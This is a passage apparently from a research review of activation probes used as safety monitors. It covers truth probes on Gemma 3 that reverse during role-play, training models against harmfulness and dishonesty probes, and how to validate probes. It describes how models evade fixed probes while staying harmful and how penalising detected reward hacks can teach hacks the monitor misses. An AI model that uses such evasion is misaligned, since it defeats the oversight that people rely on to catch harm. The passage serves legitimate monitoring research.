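A probe's reading can also change its meaning while the model stays the same. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained linear probes on Gemma 3 27B to tell true answers to yes-or-no questions from false ones. They read the activation at the word "Yes" or "No" and computed

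margin = sum over questions of (score of the true answer − score of the false answer)

A positive margin means that true answers score higher overall.

Lampinen and colleagues first told the model that it was "opposite day" and gave examples of reversed answers. The probe's margin between true and false answers became negative, and so did the margin of a similar probe for ethical answers. The probe may have been detecting which answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally the true one. The researchers therefore added opposite-day examples to the probe's training data, which produced a direction that separated true from false answers in both situations.

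Even this direction reversed in some conversations. In one, the model played a character who taught about the spiritual power of chakras and eventually claimed to be a god. In another, it discussed whether it was conscious. False answers about the conversation's topic began to score higher than true ones, while scores for general science questions barely changed. When the model argued both sides of a debate about its own consciousness, the scores changed direction each time it switched sides. Replaying a script written by another model was enough to cause a reversal, but clearly labelled science fiction had much less effect.

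The model's own accuracy on questions about chakras also fell from 78% to 0% after the conversation, so the probe seems to have tracked what the model would say in its current role. A lie detector built this way could fail just when the model starts to assert falsehoods. Choosing a new threshold wouldn't help, because the probe's ranking has reversed.

The effect was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma and nearly absent in the 4-billion one, so tests on small models may miss it. The study shows that a direction found in short prompts may not keep its meaning throughout a long conversation. It doesn't refute linear representation, since some other direction might separate true from false answers within the conversations it tested. It covers only a few conversations and didn't test probes for harmful requests.

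### Training a model against its monitor

A developer might use a probe's score in training to discourage the behaviour that the probe detects. The risk is that the model learns to lower the score but keeps the behaviour. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes the same risk for monitors that read a model's output, since penalising detected hacks can teach a model to use hacks that the monitor misses.

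*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* tested this on two models that comply with harmful requests. One was a version of Llama 3 8B with its refusal direction removed, and the other was a version of Mistral 7B that had never learned to refuse. The models wrote answers, and training penalised every token whose probe score z was above −1:

loss = average over tokens of max(0, 1 + z) + (penalty for changing answers to ordinary requests)

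The study compared a single linear probe with a polytope, which combines 16 probes and penalises each score separately. The main version first applies a non-linear function to the activation. In the transformed space, the region it accepts as harmless is bounded by 16 flat faces.

When the probes stayed fixed, the models evaded them. The probe loss fell to zero, but harmfulness stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. A network could evade a fixed probe by adding the same vector to all its activations, which lowers every score without changing how harmful and harmless activations differ. The old threshold would then miss every harmful activation, although a new probe could still separate the two classes.

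When the researchers kept updating the probes during training, the model's harmfulness fell substantially and its scores on general abilities stayed close to the original. The linear probe and the polytope had detected harm about equally well at the start, but the polytope was the better training target. In a separate experiment using dishonesty probes with Qwen3-14B, the model's honesty score under pressure rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe, 0.70 with a non-linear polytope and 0.75 with a linear polytope. So several linear boundaries can be more useful than one, even without curved boundaries.

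Newly trained linear probes still detected both concepts afterwards. For harmfulness, their AUROC was 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 before training. For dishonesty, it was 0.98 to 0.99. This is encouraging for monitoring models after such training. However, the tests used labelled answers from existing datasets, so they don't directly show that a probe would catch harm the trained model had learned to hide in its own answers.

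The trained models also rarely refused explicitly, doing so in at most 1% of responses to harmful prompts. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, the trained Llama gave a recipe for a "bomb dish" of chicken fajitas. Many other responses were garbled, especially from Mistral. The probe's score penalized certain activations during training but didn't reward good responses.

### Checking a probe before relying on it

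The most informative harmless examples share a topic, vocabulary and form with the harmful ones. For a biology monitor, these are expert discussions that use the same technical terms, and for a cheating monitor, they are honest runs that mention cheating. Without such examples, a probe can score well by detecting the topic, as the earlier tests on matched requests showed. Running a text-only classifier on the same examples helps show whether the activations add anything beyond the text.

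Choosing a threshold still requires ordinary traffic. A user who can escalate only 1% of traffic can score a recent sample and set the threshold so that 1% of it scores higher. This works without labels if harmful requests are rare, but measuring how many harmful requests the probe catches requires labelled harmful examples from the same setting. Verifying a very low false-alarm rate also takes a lot of data. If a probe raises no false alarms on n harmless conversations, one can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/n. Supporting a claim of 0.05% therefore takes about 6,000 conversations, and XSTest's 250 safe prompts can't rule out a rate of 1%.

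Linear and non-linear probes should be compared using the same activations, training examples and pooling method, at the false-alarm rate planned for deployment. Otherwise, a gain from better pooling can be mistaken for evidence of a curved boundary. If the non-linear probe does better only on data like its training set, the linear one is probably good enough. Much of the polynomial classifier's advantage on harmful prompts was limited to such data.

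Tests under distribution shift should cover conditions that are missing from the probe's training data but will occur in use, such as much longer prompts, role-play over many turns or a new version of the model. Deliberately altered inputs can defeat probes, so a probe should be only one of several safeguards.

A practical way to test a probe under distribution shift is to evaluate it on a dataset left out of its training. David and Fomin (2026) did this with 13 benchmarks and three open models in *Prompted to Discriminate*. They found that adding a short instruction to classify the user's message and reading the activation after it improved a linear probe's average AUROC by up to about 0.04. Asking for the meaningless labels "A" and "B" worked about as well as asking for "malicious" and "benign".

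In such tests, the results for each dataset matter more than the average. Simply instructing Llama 3.1 8B to read the message carefully barely changed the average AUROC, but it raised the AUROC on two datasets and lowered it on a third from 0.83 to 0.63.
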